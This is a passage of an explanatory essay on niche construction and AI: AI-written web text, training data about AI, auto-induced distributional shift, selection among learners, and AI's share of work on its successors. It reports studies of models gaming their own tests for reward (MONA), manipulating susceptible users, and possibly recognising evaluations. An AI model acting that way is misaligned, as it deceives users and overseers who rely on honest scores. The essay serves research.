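Visokay, Pan and colleagues made the broadest measurement so far in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). It covers 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive whose filtered text is used to train many language models. They estimate that 24% of crawled pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, against almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

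These figures count every page in the crawl, old and new, but newly published text contains more AI writing. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports on a study of the Internet Archive, another public web archive, in which about 35% of newly published websites were fully or partly AI-generated by mid-2025. The Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found a similar share for recent pages but a much lower share overall.

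| Source | Pages counted | Share with AI writing or editing |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | All languages, old and new | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 | English only, old and new | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | English, old and new | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | English, with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Internet Archive study, mid-2025 | English, newly published websites | About 35% |

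The gap between 33% and 10% is surprising because both teams sampled Common Crawl and used the same open detector, though Visokay and colleagues added another for English pages. Detection errors alone could explain the gap only if the detector missed more than 70% of the AI pages in Pew's sample. Differences in method probably explain some of it. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' errors and excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, while Pew analyzed each page's full body text and counted the pages that the detector flagged. Pew also compared its results with a commercial detector, which agreed on 96% of pages, but the same company makes both detectors. The true share for English pages is therefore still quite uncertain.

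The Pew Research Center's 35% figure is also uncertain. According to the methodology published with the essay, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these pages are not a random sample of the web.

Growth in AI's share of the whole crawl could slow even if its share of new text stays the same, because the overall share would approach the share in new text and then level off. Visokay and colleagues cite a finding by the firm Graphite that AI's share of newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026. But their own figure for the whole crawl kept accelerating, so AI's share was probably still rising in other kinds of pages.

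AI text is spread unevenly across the web. Among the few hundred domains with the most influential links, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% among the least connected 90% of domains. The figure was about 6% for .edu and .gov sites. A developer who favors well-connected or institutional sites will therefore collect a much smaller share of AI text than the web average.

### Changes in style and in what people write

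Pew also found that, among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026. The frequency of words that AI models favor more than doubled, but most of that rise came by early 2024, while em dashes rose mainly after 2024. Successive models may have left different marks on the web, although the changing mix of pages could also explain the pattern.

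Such counts cannot separate text that AI wrote from text by people who picked up its habits. The distinction makes little difference to the next model, since D(θ) includes both kinds of text. It matters for remedies, because a filter that removes AI-written pages leaves the pages by people who write like AI.

The Internet Archive study also found signs that increases in AI text reduce the variety of meanings and increase positive sentiment, as quoted in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026). These findings don't demonstrate that AI text has made any deployed model worse, but they do show that newer models are trained on a measurably different web than their predecessors were.

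### When the text is about AI

Text about AI systems could affect later models regardless of who wrote it. Models learn from news reports, fiction and research papers that describe how AI systems behave. If most of these texts describe AI systems that deceive people, a model might learn that AI systems act this way.

In May 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that published transcripts of an earlier Claude had affected an early version of Claude Opus 4. The transcripts came from safety experiments that placed the earlier model in fictional scenarios, and the early Opus 4 sometimes treated details of those scenarios as real. Nobody published the transcripts to teach a later Claude, so their influence was a by-product. The account relies on the company's own investigation, and one case cannot show how common such effects are.

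*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test in which models with 6.9 billion parameters were pretrained on different amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Pretraining is the stage at which a language model learns to predict a huge body of text. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against people's intentions, notably increased misaligned behavior. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training, the later stage at which developers shape a model's behavior, weakened both effects but did not remove them.

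This is good evidence that text about AI can change a model's behavior, because the researchers controlled each model's training data. It is weaker evidence about the effects of ordinary web text, since they chose how much text to add and wrote it for the experiment. The models are also small by current standards.

The experiment measures how text affects models, but the loop also depends on how much a model's behavior changes what people write about AI. For example, a misbehaving chatbot attracts news coverage, and a later model may learn from that coverage. In the simplest case, the product of the strengths of the two effects is the equivalent of ε in the market example. If the product is below 1, behavior settles at some level, possibly worse than it would be without the loop. If it is above 1, each model could behave worse than the last until something else intervenes. The product is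 probably well below 1, since developers also post-train each model and test it before release, but nobody has measured it.

### Filtering and marking the data

Developers can try to remove AI text before training. Suppose that 240 of every 1,000 pages contain AI text, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Filtering leaves 48 AI pages and about 752 others, so the AI share falls from 24% to 6%. That would be a large improvement in most of the scenarios above. But the detector would have to catch about 99.7% of AI pages to reduce the share to 0.1%, the level in the most pessimistic result.

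AI text is harder to filter out in some languages than in others. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the AI text in a non-English benchmark. Filters that work much better in English would leave data in other languages more contaminated, although AI text is currently less common on non-English pages.

Provenance marking records where a text came from when someone creates it, for example with a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output or a label in the file, so no one has to guess later. *Context Collapse* lists filtering by provenance among the ways to mitigate collapse. Marks help only if the companies whose models produce the text apply them and if they survive copying and editing, so they would miss much of the text already online. Archived copies from before late 2022 are a simpler guarantee, but a model trained only on them would know nothing of later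 events. Missing publication dates make it hard to apply the same cutoff to the live web.

Neither method addresses text about AI. A journalist's article about a deceptive chatbot is human writing, so a provenance filter would keep it. The published Claude transcripts would have needed a different safeguard, such as a distinctive string that the researchers put in every file so that developers could find and exclude them. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that developers could also add documents about well-behaved AI to the training data. A developer that does this is deliberately changing the environment that its next model learns from, whereas most AI text reaches training data without anyone intending to teach a model.

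### A theory that names the loop

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) connects training data with niche construction most directly. Dalla Riva examines which distinctions a language model must learn, and uses "task ecology" to mean the mixture of contexts in which the model has to predict the next piece of text. Dalla Riva proves that a model can reach the lowest possible loss only if it separates all the states of the world that those contexts distinguish. Confusing states that the contexts do not distinguish does not increase the loss.

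If models also face pressure to stay simple, they may drop rare distinctions. As a made-up example, suppose that telling two similar medicines apart lowers the loss by 0.5 on texts where the difference matters, and that these texts make up 10% of the data. The average gain is 0.05, so the model should keep the distinction if the penalty for the added complexity is 0.03. If AI pages that ignore the difference cut the share of relevant texts to 5%, the gain falls to 0.025 and the model should drop the distinction. It would then write more pages that confuse the medicines. Dalla Riva's threshold compares two versions of a model under an assumed complexity penalty, so it does not describe how training actually works.

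A small experiment in the paper shows how the mixture of training text affects what a model learns. Dalla Riva trained small language models on computer code, varying how much of it contained brackets and never telling the models which code was correct. With all brackets removed, the models could not tell correctly bracketed code from scrambled code (a score of −0.002). The score rose to 0.46 when 10% of the code had brackets and to 0.78 when all of it did.

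Dalla Riva's paper applies the term "niche construction" to the loop in which model-written text enters later training data. It notes that later models might come to represent accurately a world that earlier models partly made, much as the market forecast of 20 is accurate because of its own effect. But its equations hold the environment fixed, and Dalla Riva explicitly leaves out the feedback because modeling it would require a second set of equations for how the world and the training tasks change. In Lewontin's terms, the paper supplies f, the response to the environment, but no g that depends on the organisms. Perdomo and colleagues supply both, but for one model at a time and without memory. A full theory would need to include a population of models and a store of text that outlasts them.

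### Taught, not selected

In the cases above, AI text shapes successor models but does not select among them, a distinction biologists would make. Training adjusts one set of parameters to fit the data, and no rival models leave more or fewer descendants as a result. Dalla Riva makes the same distinction, treating training within one model as development and reserving the term "evolution" for competition among whole models and their lineages.

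In the paper's simulation of such competition, each small model carried a "recipe" for how much bracketed code to include in training, and models that judged code better were more likely to pass on their recipes. Over 25 generations, the average share of bracketed code rose from 47% to 89%. The recipes are heritable variants under selection, but there is no niche construction because no model wrote any of the code.

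The training-data route meets the test of modification, because AI text now makes up a substantial part of the web. It does not by itself meet the test of changed selection. It also does not meet the test of evolutionary response, because the resulting differences in later models come from learning from different text rather than from selection. The web acts as part of the models' developmental niche, and a habit that passes from one model to the next through text resembles the macaques' tradition of using stone tools.

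Ecological inheritance is a closer analogy here than for a fixed planner among its sensors. Text from one company's model can enter another company's training data, just as soil worked by earthworms affects unrelated worms. The effect also outlasts the changed environment. Restoring the original conditions resets a fixed planner, but restoring the web to its 2021 state would not change existing models. Only further training could remove what they have learned.

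## When a modified environment affects which AI systems are kept

Training one model on changed text is closer to teaching than to selection. But developers also train several versions of a system, compare them, and copy or build on the ones that do best. If an AI system has changed the conditions of that comparison, it may have changed which version developers keep. This kind of selection comes closest to niche construction as biologists define it, because the versions differ, pass on their differences, and leave unequal numbers of copies.

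### Learners that change their own test

The clearest demonstration, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), uses learning systems far simpler than today's language models. The paper introduced the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in an algorithm's incoming data caused by the algorithm's own behavior. Its main example is a news site that judges its recommendation system by how well it predicts clicks. The system can improve its score by making better predictions, or by changing its audience until clicks become easier to predict, for instance by driving away readers with unusual tastes.

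Such shifts are not always bad. A collision warning that works well prevents crashes and so changes its own data, as its designers intended. The worry is shifts that raise the score in a way nobody wanted. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. For example, a recommender that learns only from the current click gets no feedback showing that driving readers away would raise its score later.

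To find out which training methods keep such incentives hidden, they built very simple "unit tests". In one of them, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Training counts only the current round's reward, so the learner should defect every time to pass the test. The previous choice acts as the learner's environment, so each action changes the environment for the next round.

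In the other unit test, the learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both are centered on zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. Raising that prediction from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance later, which lowers the total error if that variance is above 0.25. A learner passes if it keeps predicting zero.

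Ordinary training methods passed both tests almost every time.

### Adding selection

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After an interval of a set number of steps, it ranks the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the learners' parameters, so they inherit the behavior that successful learners have acquired. In this experiment, the ranking used each learner's score on the last step of the interval.

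Suppose that two of ten learners always cooperate and the other eight always defect. On the last step the cooperators score 0 and the defectors −0.5, so two defectors become copies of cooperators. Replacement alone would make all ten learners cooperate after four rounds. But each learner's own training pushes it back toward defecting, so the outcome depends on which process is stronger. As expected, shorter intervals and larger populations led to more failures, and learners in large populations often failed both tests.

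The developer left the rewards unchanged and added only a procedure for choosing which learners to keep. This was enough to bring out behavior that the training was meant to suppress.

This case meets all three of Matthews and colleagues' tests, although the environment consists of only one fact about the last round. The learner modifies its environment, the modification affects which learners score well, and cooperation spreads as a result.

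Some learners failed even when the interval was a single step, which is too short for the outer procedure to reward a delayed benefit directly. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to be in the better situation when learners are ranked. Selection can therefore favor constructors without foresight, as long as they tend to be found in the surroundings they have built. Constructing variants spread the same way in Silver and Di Paolo's spatial model.

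Failure also occurred without selection among learners. In three of five experiments, a single learner using a standard method called Q-learning kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It estimated the value of each choice from past rewards. Because its choices tended to repeat, each estimate came mostly from rounds that followed the same choice, which made cooperating look about as good as defecting. A system's exploitation of its own effects on the environment is therefore not enough to show that selection among variants produced it.

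### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping as a remedy. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from its cooperation. If there are more learners than steps between rankings, the next ranking happens before any learner returns to a copy it has improved.

If a share f of the other learners cooperate, a cooperator now averages f − 1 and a defector f − 0.5. Both gain equally from other learners' cooperation, but cooperating lowers a learner's own average by 0.5, so selection favors defectors. Similarly, in the two-locus model, a resource that the whole population shares helps everyone equally, so it gives constructors no advantage.

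Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, except in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

### The recommendation experiment

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with several types of user and article. Showing an article to a user type increases that type's interest in the topic. User types become more likely to return if they like the top article and less likely if they dislike it. The researchers built in both effects, so the experiment could only test whether selection among recommenders would strengthen them. They ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, using accuracy to decide every ten steps which recommenders to copy.

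With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner. Users' interests changed faster and further, and the makeup of the audience also changed faster. After a few hundred steps the audience had typically shrunk to a single type of user. More accurate recommenders might cause more drift even without selection, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Selection was linked to greater drift only above 60% accuracy, and to less drift at low accuracy. They take this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders could exploit the incentive.

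Context swapping did not work in the recommendation task. One possible reason is that recommenders that match each user's current tastes also strengthen those tastes, so the audience drifts whichever recommender benefits. Context swapping removes the reward for investing in an audience, but it cannot stop changes that happen without that reward. The failure matters because the recommendation task is much closer to a real product than the unit tests are.

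### Has anyone repeated this with language models?

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, a later post by one of the 2020 paper's authors, discusses using the cooperation test on language models. This is difficult because the test evaluates training methods rather than finished models. A researcher could explain the game in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording, and a model that cooperated might only be imitating people who plan ahead. The more direct option is to train the model further on the game, rewarding only the current round. The author would treat failure there as "fairly strong evidence that the system is malign", but notes that a capable model might recognize the test, since the paper is probably in its training data. The post proposes designs but reports no results.

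*MONA* (2025) later tested related behavior. In one task, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, earning a higher reward the more of its own tests the program passed. The tests are part of the environment for the next step, so writing easy ones raises the later reward. Models that learned from the combined outcome of both steps exploited this, while models that learned from each step separately, with an overseer judging the likely longer-term effects, did not. The researchers had prompted the model to perform badly at the start, because it was already too good at such tasks for training to improve it. The result supports the idea behind context swapping, which is to stop a learner from collecting the later benefits of its earlier changes. But the experiment involved one model learning across steps, not a population of competing variants.

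Developers sometimes want a model to act on the delayed effects of its decisions. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes training an agent to run a simulated food business in which shortages today lose customers later. The agent recognized the effects of running out of stock in its written reasoning about equally often before and after training (84.7% and 85.6%), but after training it kept its commitments to protect customers more consistently. A business manager would want this, but the same training could also teach an agent to exploit its effects on the people who judge it. Whether hiding an incentive is desirable therefore depends on the task.

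People who judge models are an especially important part of the environment because their opinions help decide which models are kept. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that models trained on user feedback can learn to recognize a small minority of already susceptible users who are pleased by harmful behavior, and to behave harmfully only with them. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) raises the further possibility that models optimized to win over audiences could change the preferences audiences use to judge them, but its experiments used simulated audiences, so this remains a conjecture for real people.

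Developers' own tests are a more concrete way for this to happen. According to *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026), some companies evaluate a candidate model by replaying conversations that users had with models already in use. Those users have adapted to the earlier models. If the current model handles short commands well and long requests badly, users will learn to send short commands, and the replayed conversations will contain few long requests. A candidate that is excellent at long requests would then look worse than if users knew what it could do, and the earlier model would have influenced the selection of its successor. Only the company could tell, from its own comparisons, whether this has ever changed which model it released.

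### A sham control for niche construction

Population-based training selects systems by a score that people chose. Sharma (2026), in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, tested niche construction among digital agents that evolve without such a score. In a system called Genesis, 512 agents live on a grid of 128 by 128 cells in which two background chemicals react and spread. At each step an agent can move, secrete a further chemical or do nothing, according to rules in its genome. Genomes have to satisfy physical constraints. For example, the system rejects offspring whose genomes would need too much energy to maintain.

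Sharma hypothesized that secretion would make the agents' behavior more complex, because each generation would inherit surroundings that earlier generations had altered. In the real condition, secreting used 0.05 units of energy and added the chemical to the surrounding cells. In the sham condition, secreting used the same amount of energy, but the software blocked the chemical. Any difference between the conditions could therefore come only from the chemical, not from the energy used to produce it.

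| Average over ten runs of 50,000 generations | Real secretion | Sham secretion |
|---|---|---|
| Level of secreted chemical | 0.4776 | 0 |
| Complexity of the agents' sequences of actions | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Growth in the complexity of behavior across the population | 0 | 0 |

The agents clearly changed their environment, but this did not make them more complex. This is good evidence that a modified environment is not enough to increase complexity in this kind of agent. It also counts against a common hope in artificial life research that evolution will keep producing novelty once organisms can alter their surroundings.

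But niche construction theory is not mainly about complexity. In the two-locus model, a changed resource makes one gene variant replace another that may be equally complex. Sharma concludes from the identical scores that the agents' internal rules did not change in response to the chemical. The scores don't establish this, because different rules can produce equally complex behavior. Comparing how common each genetic variant became in the two conditions would directly test whether the rules changed.

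It is also unclear how the secreted chemical could have affected the agents. Their listed senses cover only the two background chemicals and their own energy. If that list is complete, and the secreted chemical did not alter anything else that affects survival, it created no selection pressure, so the result was to be expected. Genesis also adjusts the severity of its constraints to keep 70% to 90% of agents viable, which could cancel out an effect on survival.

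Sharma attributes the null result partly to the genome, which was built from a fixed set of instructions. A later version replaced that genome with a small network that mutations can enlarge, and protected new designs from early competition. In that version, genome complexity and the number of species differed between real and sham conditions. The test had only four starting points and 5,000 generations, and Sharma calls it preliminary.

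The sham control is also useful outside Genesis. A company could let several versions of a coding agent edit a shared instruction file, then discard the edits in half of the trials before comparing the versions. Each version would spend the same effort on editing whether or not its edits were kept. If a different version won when the edits were kept, the edits would have changed which version was selected.

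### Inheriting a shelter from the outside

Ecological inheritance can matter greatly and can do harm, as a simulation with physical structures shows. In *Evolution of Complex Niche-Constructing Behaviors and Ecological Inheritance of Adaptive Structures*, Chiba, Suzuki and Arita (2020) evolved simulated prey that place boxes and boards to defend themselves from a predator. Genes set the connections in each creature's small neural network, and creatures that were caught less often left more offspring. There was no penalty for placing objects. Some lineages built a shell around themselves, some closed themselves in against the edge of the landscape (a "barnacle" strategy), and some built a wall.

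Chiba and colleagues varied two kinds of inheritance. Offspring could inherit their parent's objects, each of which had a chance of disappearing, and they could start life where their parent had finished. The team ran five trials of each combination of settings, each lasting 1,000 generations with 40 creatures per generation.

| What offspring inherited | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| Neither objects nor birthplace | Higher than with objects alone |
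| Objects only | Very low |
| Birthplace only | Highest |
| Objects and birthplace | Higher than with objects alone |

Offspring that inherited a shelter but started life outside it usually could not get in, so the predator caught them repeatedly. Those that started inside could use the shelter but had to repair it as objects vanished or the predator damaged it. In an earlier simulation by the same group, fitness was lowest when inherited objects were moderately likely to disappear, because a partial structure tended to be useless or harmful.

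Inheriting objects also changed which strategies evolved. When offspring inherited only the birthplace, most of the successful structures were barnacles. When they also inherited objects, there were more shells, although barnacles remained the most common. The researchers sorted the structures by hand and warn of possible bias near the boundaries between types. Still, the simulation meets all three tests, because genes varied, inherited structures changed which behavior succeeded, and different behavior evolved. Coding agents lack this selection, but they face a related problem, because a new session inherits an earlier session's files without the working knowledge behind them.

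### Rebuilding the world to suit AI

Outside simulations, people do much of the modifying. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that people increasingly adapt their surroundings to AI, which he calls "enveloping". In industrial robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. A dishwasher succeeds because its designers enclosed a simple machine in a box suited to it, instead of building a robot that washes dishes at a sink.

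Some website owners now publish plain-text guides for language models, and programmers add instruction files to their repositories for coding agents. Working habits are changing too. In Anthropic's usage data for its coding agent, Claude Code, the longest stretches of work without human intervention (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) notes that the increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better surrounding software and growing trust explain more of it than better models do. But the paper also cites a 2025 report from MIT's NANDA project in which 95% of companies' AI pilots produced no measurable return, so most workplaces probably have not yet reorganized around AI to much effect.

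Enveloping changes selection only if it helps some AI systems more than others. Suppose a company compares two coding agents before and after reorganizing its code around agent A:

| | Tasks completed, original code | Tasks completed, reorganized code |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 55% | 70% |
| Agent B | 60% | 65% |

The company would have chosen B for the original code but chooses A for the reorganized code, so the reorganization changed which agent it keeps. If both agents had improved by ten points, the company would have chosen B either way, though the reorganization would still have made AI more useful and might have changed whether the company used agents or hired programmers. An instruction file that every company's agent can read will probably help them all to a similar degree, whereas a workflow built around one company's tools is more likely to favor that company's next model.

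Running both agents on both versions of the code would settle the question in any particular case. Companies are most likely to have success rates from before and after the code changed for the agent they already use, which are not enough to settle it.

In enveloping, people are the constructors and AI systems are the recipients. The definition of niche construction allows this, but it means that people, rather than AI, modified the environment.

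### AI's share of the work on its successors

AI systems also directly help build later ones. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on how much AI has sped up the company's own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits when Claude Code launched in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024.

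Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

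In September 2026 Anthropic added a broader measure, saying that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised that work.

These are all the company's own figures, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. Nolan (2026) notes in *Fortune* that the June report appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and calling for an industrywide pause, so it had reasons both to impress investors and to alarm regulators. A share of merged code is also a poor measure of influence, because a thousand lines of routine interface code raise the share more than ten lines that change how a model learns.

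Even taken at face value, most of this helps to make the next system. Code that Claude writes for a training run helps to produce a successor, much as a parent's body helps to produce its offspring, but it doesn't favor one possible successor over another. Faster training code could indirectly speed up selection without changing its direction, because a developer with the same computers can train and compare more versions.

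Claude would affect the direction if it wrote the tests that developers use to compare candidate models, or recommended which candidate to pursue. The 80% figure does not separate such code from the rest. In a more relevant Anthropic experiment, models were given the record of a research session up to the point where the researcher was about to take a wrong turn. Mythos Preview picked a better next step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. But the experiment used only sessions in which the researcher had gone wrong, so it probably overstates the model's advantage in ordinary research.

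People still make many of the decisions in AI development. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes engineers directing and reviewing code instead of typing it, and The Decoder reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If reviewers cannot keep up, developers may use AI for more of the review, and earlier models would then help determine which changes are made to their successors.

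AI systems write training tasks as well as code. Zong and colleagues review methods in which one model generates tasks for another and adjusts their difficulty based on how often the other succeeds. Some methods turn an agent's failed attempts into new exercises, or build programming exercises from its earlier repairs. This creates a feedback loop, because the agent's behavior changes its environment, which then changes the agent. Usually, though, the tasks train a single agent and belong to its developmental niche.

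Other methods in the review do involve selection. Some generate several versions of an agent and several candidate reward functions, which are the rules that score the agent during training, and keep the reward functions that work best. The reward functions are therefore variants under selection, and AI both writes them and learns from them. People still designed the procedure that determines what counts as best.

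### The claim that coding agents are niche constructors

In a March 2026 paper, Baciak and colleagues apply the biological term to AI. They mainly argue that AI develops in bursts, like the pattern some biologists see in the fossil record, and that different institutions favor different models. In one section, they call recent agent systems "niche constructors" and give three examples. Claude Code reshapes the codebases it works on, which creates new possibilities for its later work. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, passes skills to robots, whose new abilities then become available to the agents. AI agents contributed 110 code optimizations in 12 hours to researcher Andrej Karpathy's project for training small language models cheaply.

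These examples make a reasonable case that AI systems modify their environments, but Baciak and colleagues only assert that the modified environment reshapes the selection pressures on later systems. They don't compare agents in modified and unmodified environments, or show that a later system differs because of such a change. The evidence from coding also casts some doubt on the first example, since the agents that Pan, Zhang and colleagues tested did worse on their own inherited code than on the developers'. That result doesn't refute the claim, because niche construction can harm the constructor, but the modification didn't help the agent's later work as the example suggests.

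The paper's equations don't contain the feedback either. Baciak and colleagues define an AI system's fitness in a given setting as a weighted sum of its scores for capability, trust, affordability and compliance with local requirements. A regulated European bank might give trust a weight of 0.35, while a Silicon Valley startup might give capability 0.45. The weights express selection pressures well, because the same system can rank first at the startup and last at the bank. But they depend only on the setting, and nothing an AI system does can change them, so in Lewontin's terms the equation for the environment leaves out the organisms.

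One equation comes closer to describing this effect. It multiplies the chances that a model avoids a trust-damaging incident in each place it operates, so trust falls as deployment spreads. With a 1% chance of an incident in each of 100 places, about 37% of the original trust remains. The formula applies this loss only to the model itself, and a successor starts without it. If the distrust instead outlasted the model and made buyers warier of its successors or rivals, the model would have changed the selection pressure on other AI systems.

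Baciak and colleagues do not regard niche construction as a new stage in AI development, because it has not suddenly changed which systems dominate. They also say that AI systems have not yet begun to redesign themselves without people. Two of the three work at a company, Ekta. They offer their framework as a way to organize events and leave its full calibration against data to later work. A first step would be to estimate the weights from purchasing records before and after an organization adopts coding agents, and to check whether the change favors some agents over others.

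## Where the analogy fails

Better purchasing records could show whether AI systems change the selection pressures on later ones, but AI systems would still differ from organisms in how they pass on traits, who decides which of them to keep, and how easily someone can undo their effects. Some of these differences break the analogy, while others have counterparts in biology.

### How successors inherit

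What an earthworm learns does not change the DNA in its eggs, so the results of its work reach later worms mainly through the soil. AI developers face no such barrier. They can make a successor in several ways:

- They can copy a model's weights, which are its learned parameters, and train the copy further. The successor starts with everything its predecessor learned.
- They can train a new model to imitate an older model's output, which researchers call distillation.
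- They can train a new model from scratch. Nothing passes directly from the older model's weights, but developers usually reuse data, code and methods.

Copying and distillation pass traits that an older model acquired in training directly to a newer one, a kind of inheritance biologists call Lamarckian.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare how quickly populations adapt with and without it. In their model, each individual picks one of two actions. Chance decides which action succeeds in each generation, and everyone who picked the other leaves no offspring. If one action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a share p of its members pick it, because a lineage that always picked the same action would die out the first time it failed. If a share f pick it instead, the lineage loses

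p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

in expected log growth per generation. In their main example, p shifts from 0.4 to 0.6. Individuals that behave as before then lose 0.081, or about 8% of their growth, in every generation. Only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new way. Lo and Zhao simulated how long the population takes to remove 99% of the loss.

| Mechanism | What changes behavior | Average generations needed |
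|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Selection spreads the lineage that already behaves in the new way | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Individuals also learn 10% of the remaining gap, and offspring inherit the result | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Before learning, a search also closes a random share of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | The same, keeping the best of ten attempts | 3.9 |

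Part of this ranking follows from the assumptions. In the model, every variant moves toward the right behavior, whereas real modifications often make a system worse. Learning also has to close more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation to outperform selection in the long run. Nothing the population does affects p, so the model contains no niche construction.

If the shift lasted only 20 generations, selection alone would typically spread the new behavior from 0.01% of the population to about 0.05%. With Lamarckian inheritance, learners would close 88% of the gap in that time, and would lose that gain about as quickly once the old conditions returned. A short-lived change can therefore affect AI systems more than organisms, but AI systems should stop responding to it sooner after it ends. Learners also don't need a lucky mutation, which the Central Asian herders may have lacked.

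Inheriting what a parent learned can look more useful than it is if the control is poorly chosen. In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology*, Wu, Li and Yu (2026) simulated individuals that rest, harvest or divide on a grid and learn from the results. Offspring started life with either part of what their parent had learned or random changes of the same size. With real learning, populations filled at least 95% of the grid in all 20 runs. With random changes that could affect any situation, at most 2 of 20 runs succeeded, but 18 did when the changes affected only situations the parent had learned about. Compared with this second control, the benefit of real learning was mostly speed, since populations took 2,290 sweeps of the grid instead of 7,160 (counting failed runs at the limit of 20,000).

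### Training data as environment and as heredity

In distillation, the older model's output is both the environment in which the new model learns and the material that carries the older model's traits. This makes it hard to apply the definition of ecological inheritance, which requires distinguishing the environment from the genes, as biologists usually can.

Suppose a model overuses a phrase and its successor does the same. The developer may have copied the weights, distilled the older model, or trained on web pages that contain the phrase. Only the web pages resemble soil that earlier organisms have altered. One way to distinguish these routes is by who receives the material. Weights and distillation data usually go to a model the developer has chosen, as genes go to offspring, whereas text on the open web also reaches the models of companies that never meant to learn from it. This criterion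 is imperfect, because a rival can collect a public chatbot's answers and distill from them.

Biology has unclear cases too. Human children learn from their parents and from books by strangers, and Odling-Smee and Laland place both in the external channel of inheritance. The overlap between data and heredity makes the term "ecological inheritance" harder to apply to AI, but developers can still measure the data's effect. They can train two models from the same starting point, one with the older model's text and one without, which biologists could not do with people.

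### Persistence without descent

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey raises a more basic doubt about whether today's AI systems have descendants at all. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), he says that systems such as large language models show "persistence without descent". Retraining carries improvements into the next version, much like Lamarckian inheritance, but the systems do not reproduce.

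Rainey's subject is how new kinds of evolving individual arise. Ancient microbes, for example, merged into the complex cell, and their descendants now reproduce as a unit. He calls such a transition "autogenic" if the new component comes from within a lineage instead of joining it from outside. AI could be a component of this kind because people make it. He considers three routes:

- AI remains an infrastructure that people retrain. It changes the conditions in which humans survive and reproduce, but only humans evolve in the Darwinian sense.
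- AI systems reproduce, vary and evolve by themselves, and then form partnerships with humans, as some species do with one another.
- Each child receives an AI system derived from those its parents used. The human and the AI become a single inherited unit, and selection acts on the pair.

The infrastructure route fits current systems best, and it reverses the analogy. People are both the constructors and the recipients, and AI is part of the environment they have constructed. This would be niche construction in the ordinary biological sense if AI changed which people leave more children. Rainey presents this as a possibility but does not measure it.

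The analogy with niche construction is weakest when parents pass AI systems to their children. A beaver's dam affects the next generation but remains part of its surroundings, whereas Rainey thinks an inherited AI system would be part of the inheritance that links parent and offspring. He notes that families already hand down devices, subscriptions and settings, but calls the analysis speculative.

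Rapid turnover is one obstacle. If a family replaced its AI system every year and each replacement kept 80% of what was particular to the old one, less than 0.4% of the first system's particular features would remain after 25 years, roughly a human generation. Selection could hardly act on a pairing that changes so much between parent and child, unless institutions ensured that each replacement kept far more of the old system.

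### The argument from natural selection

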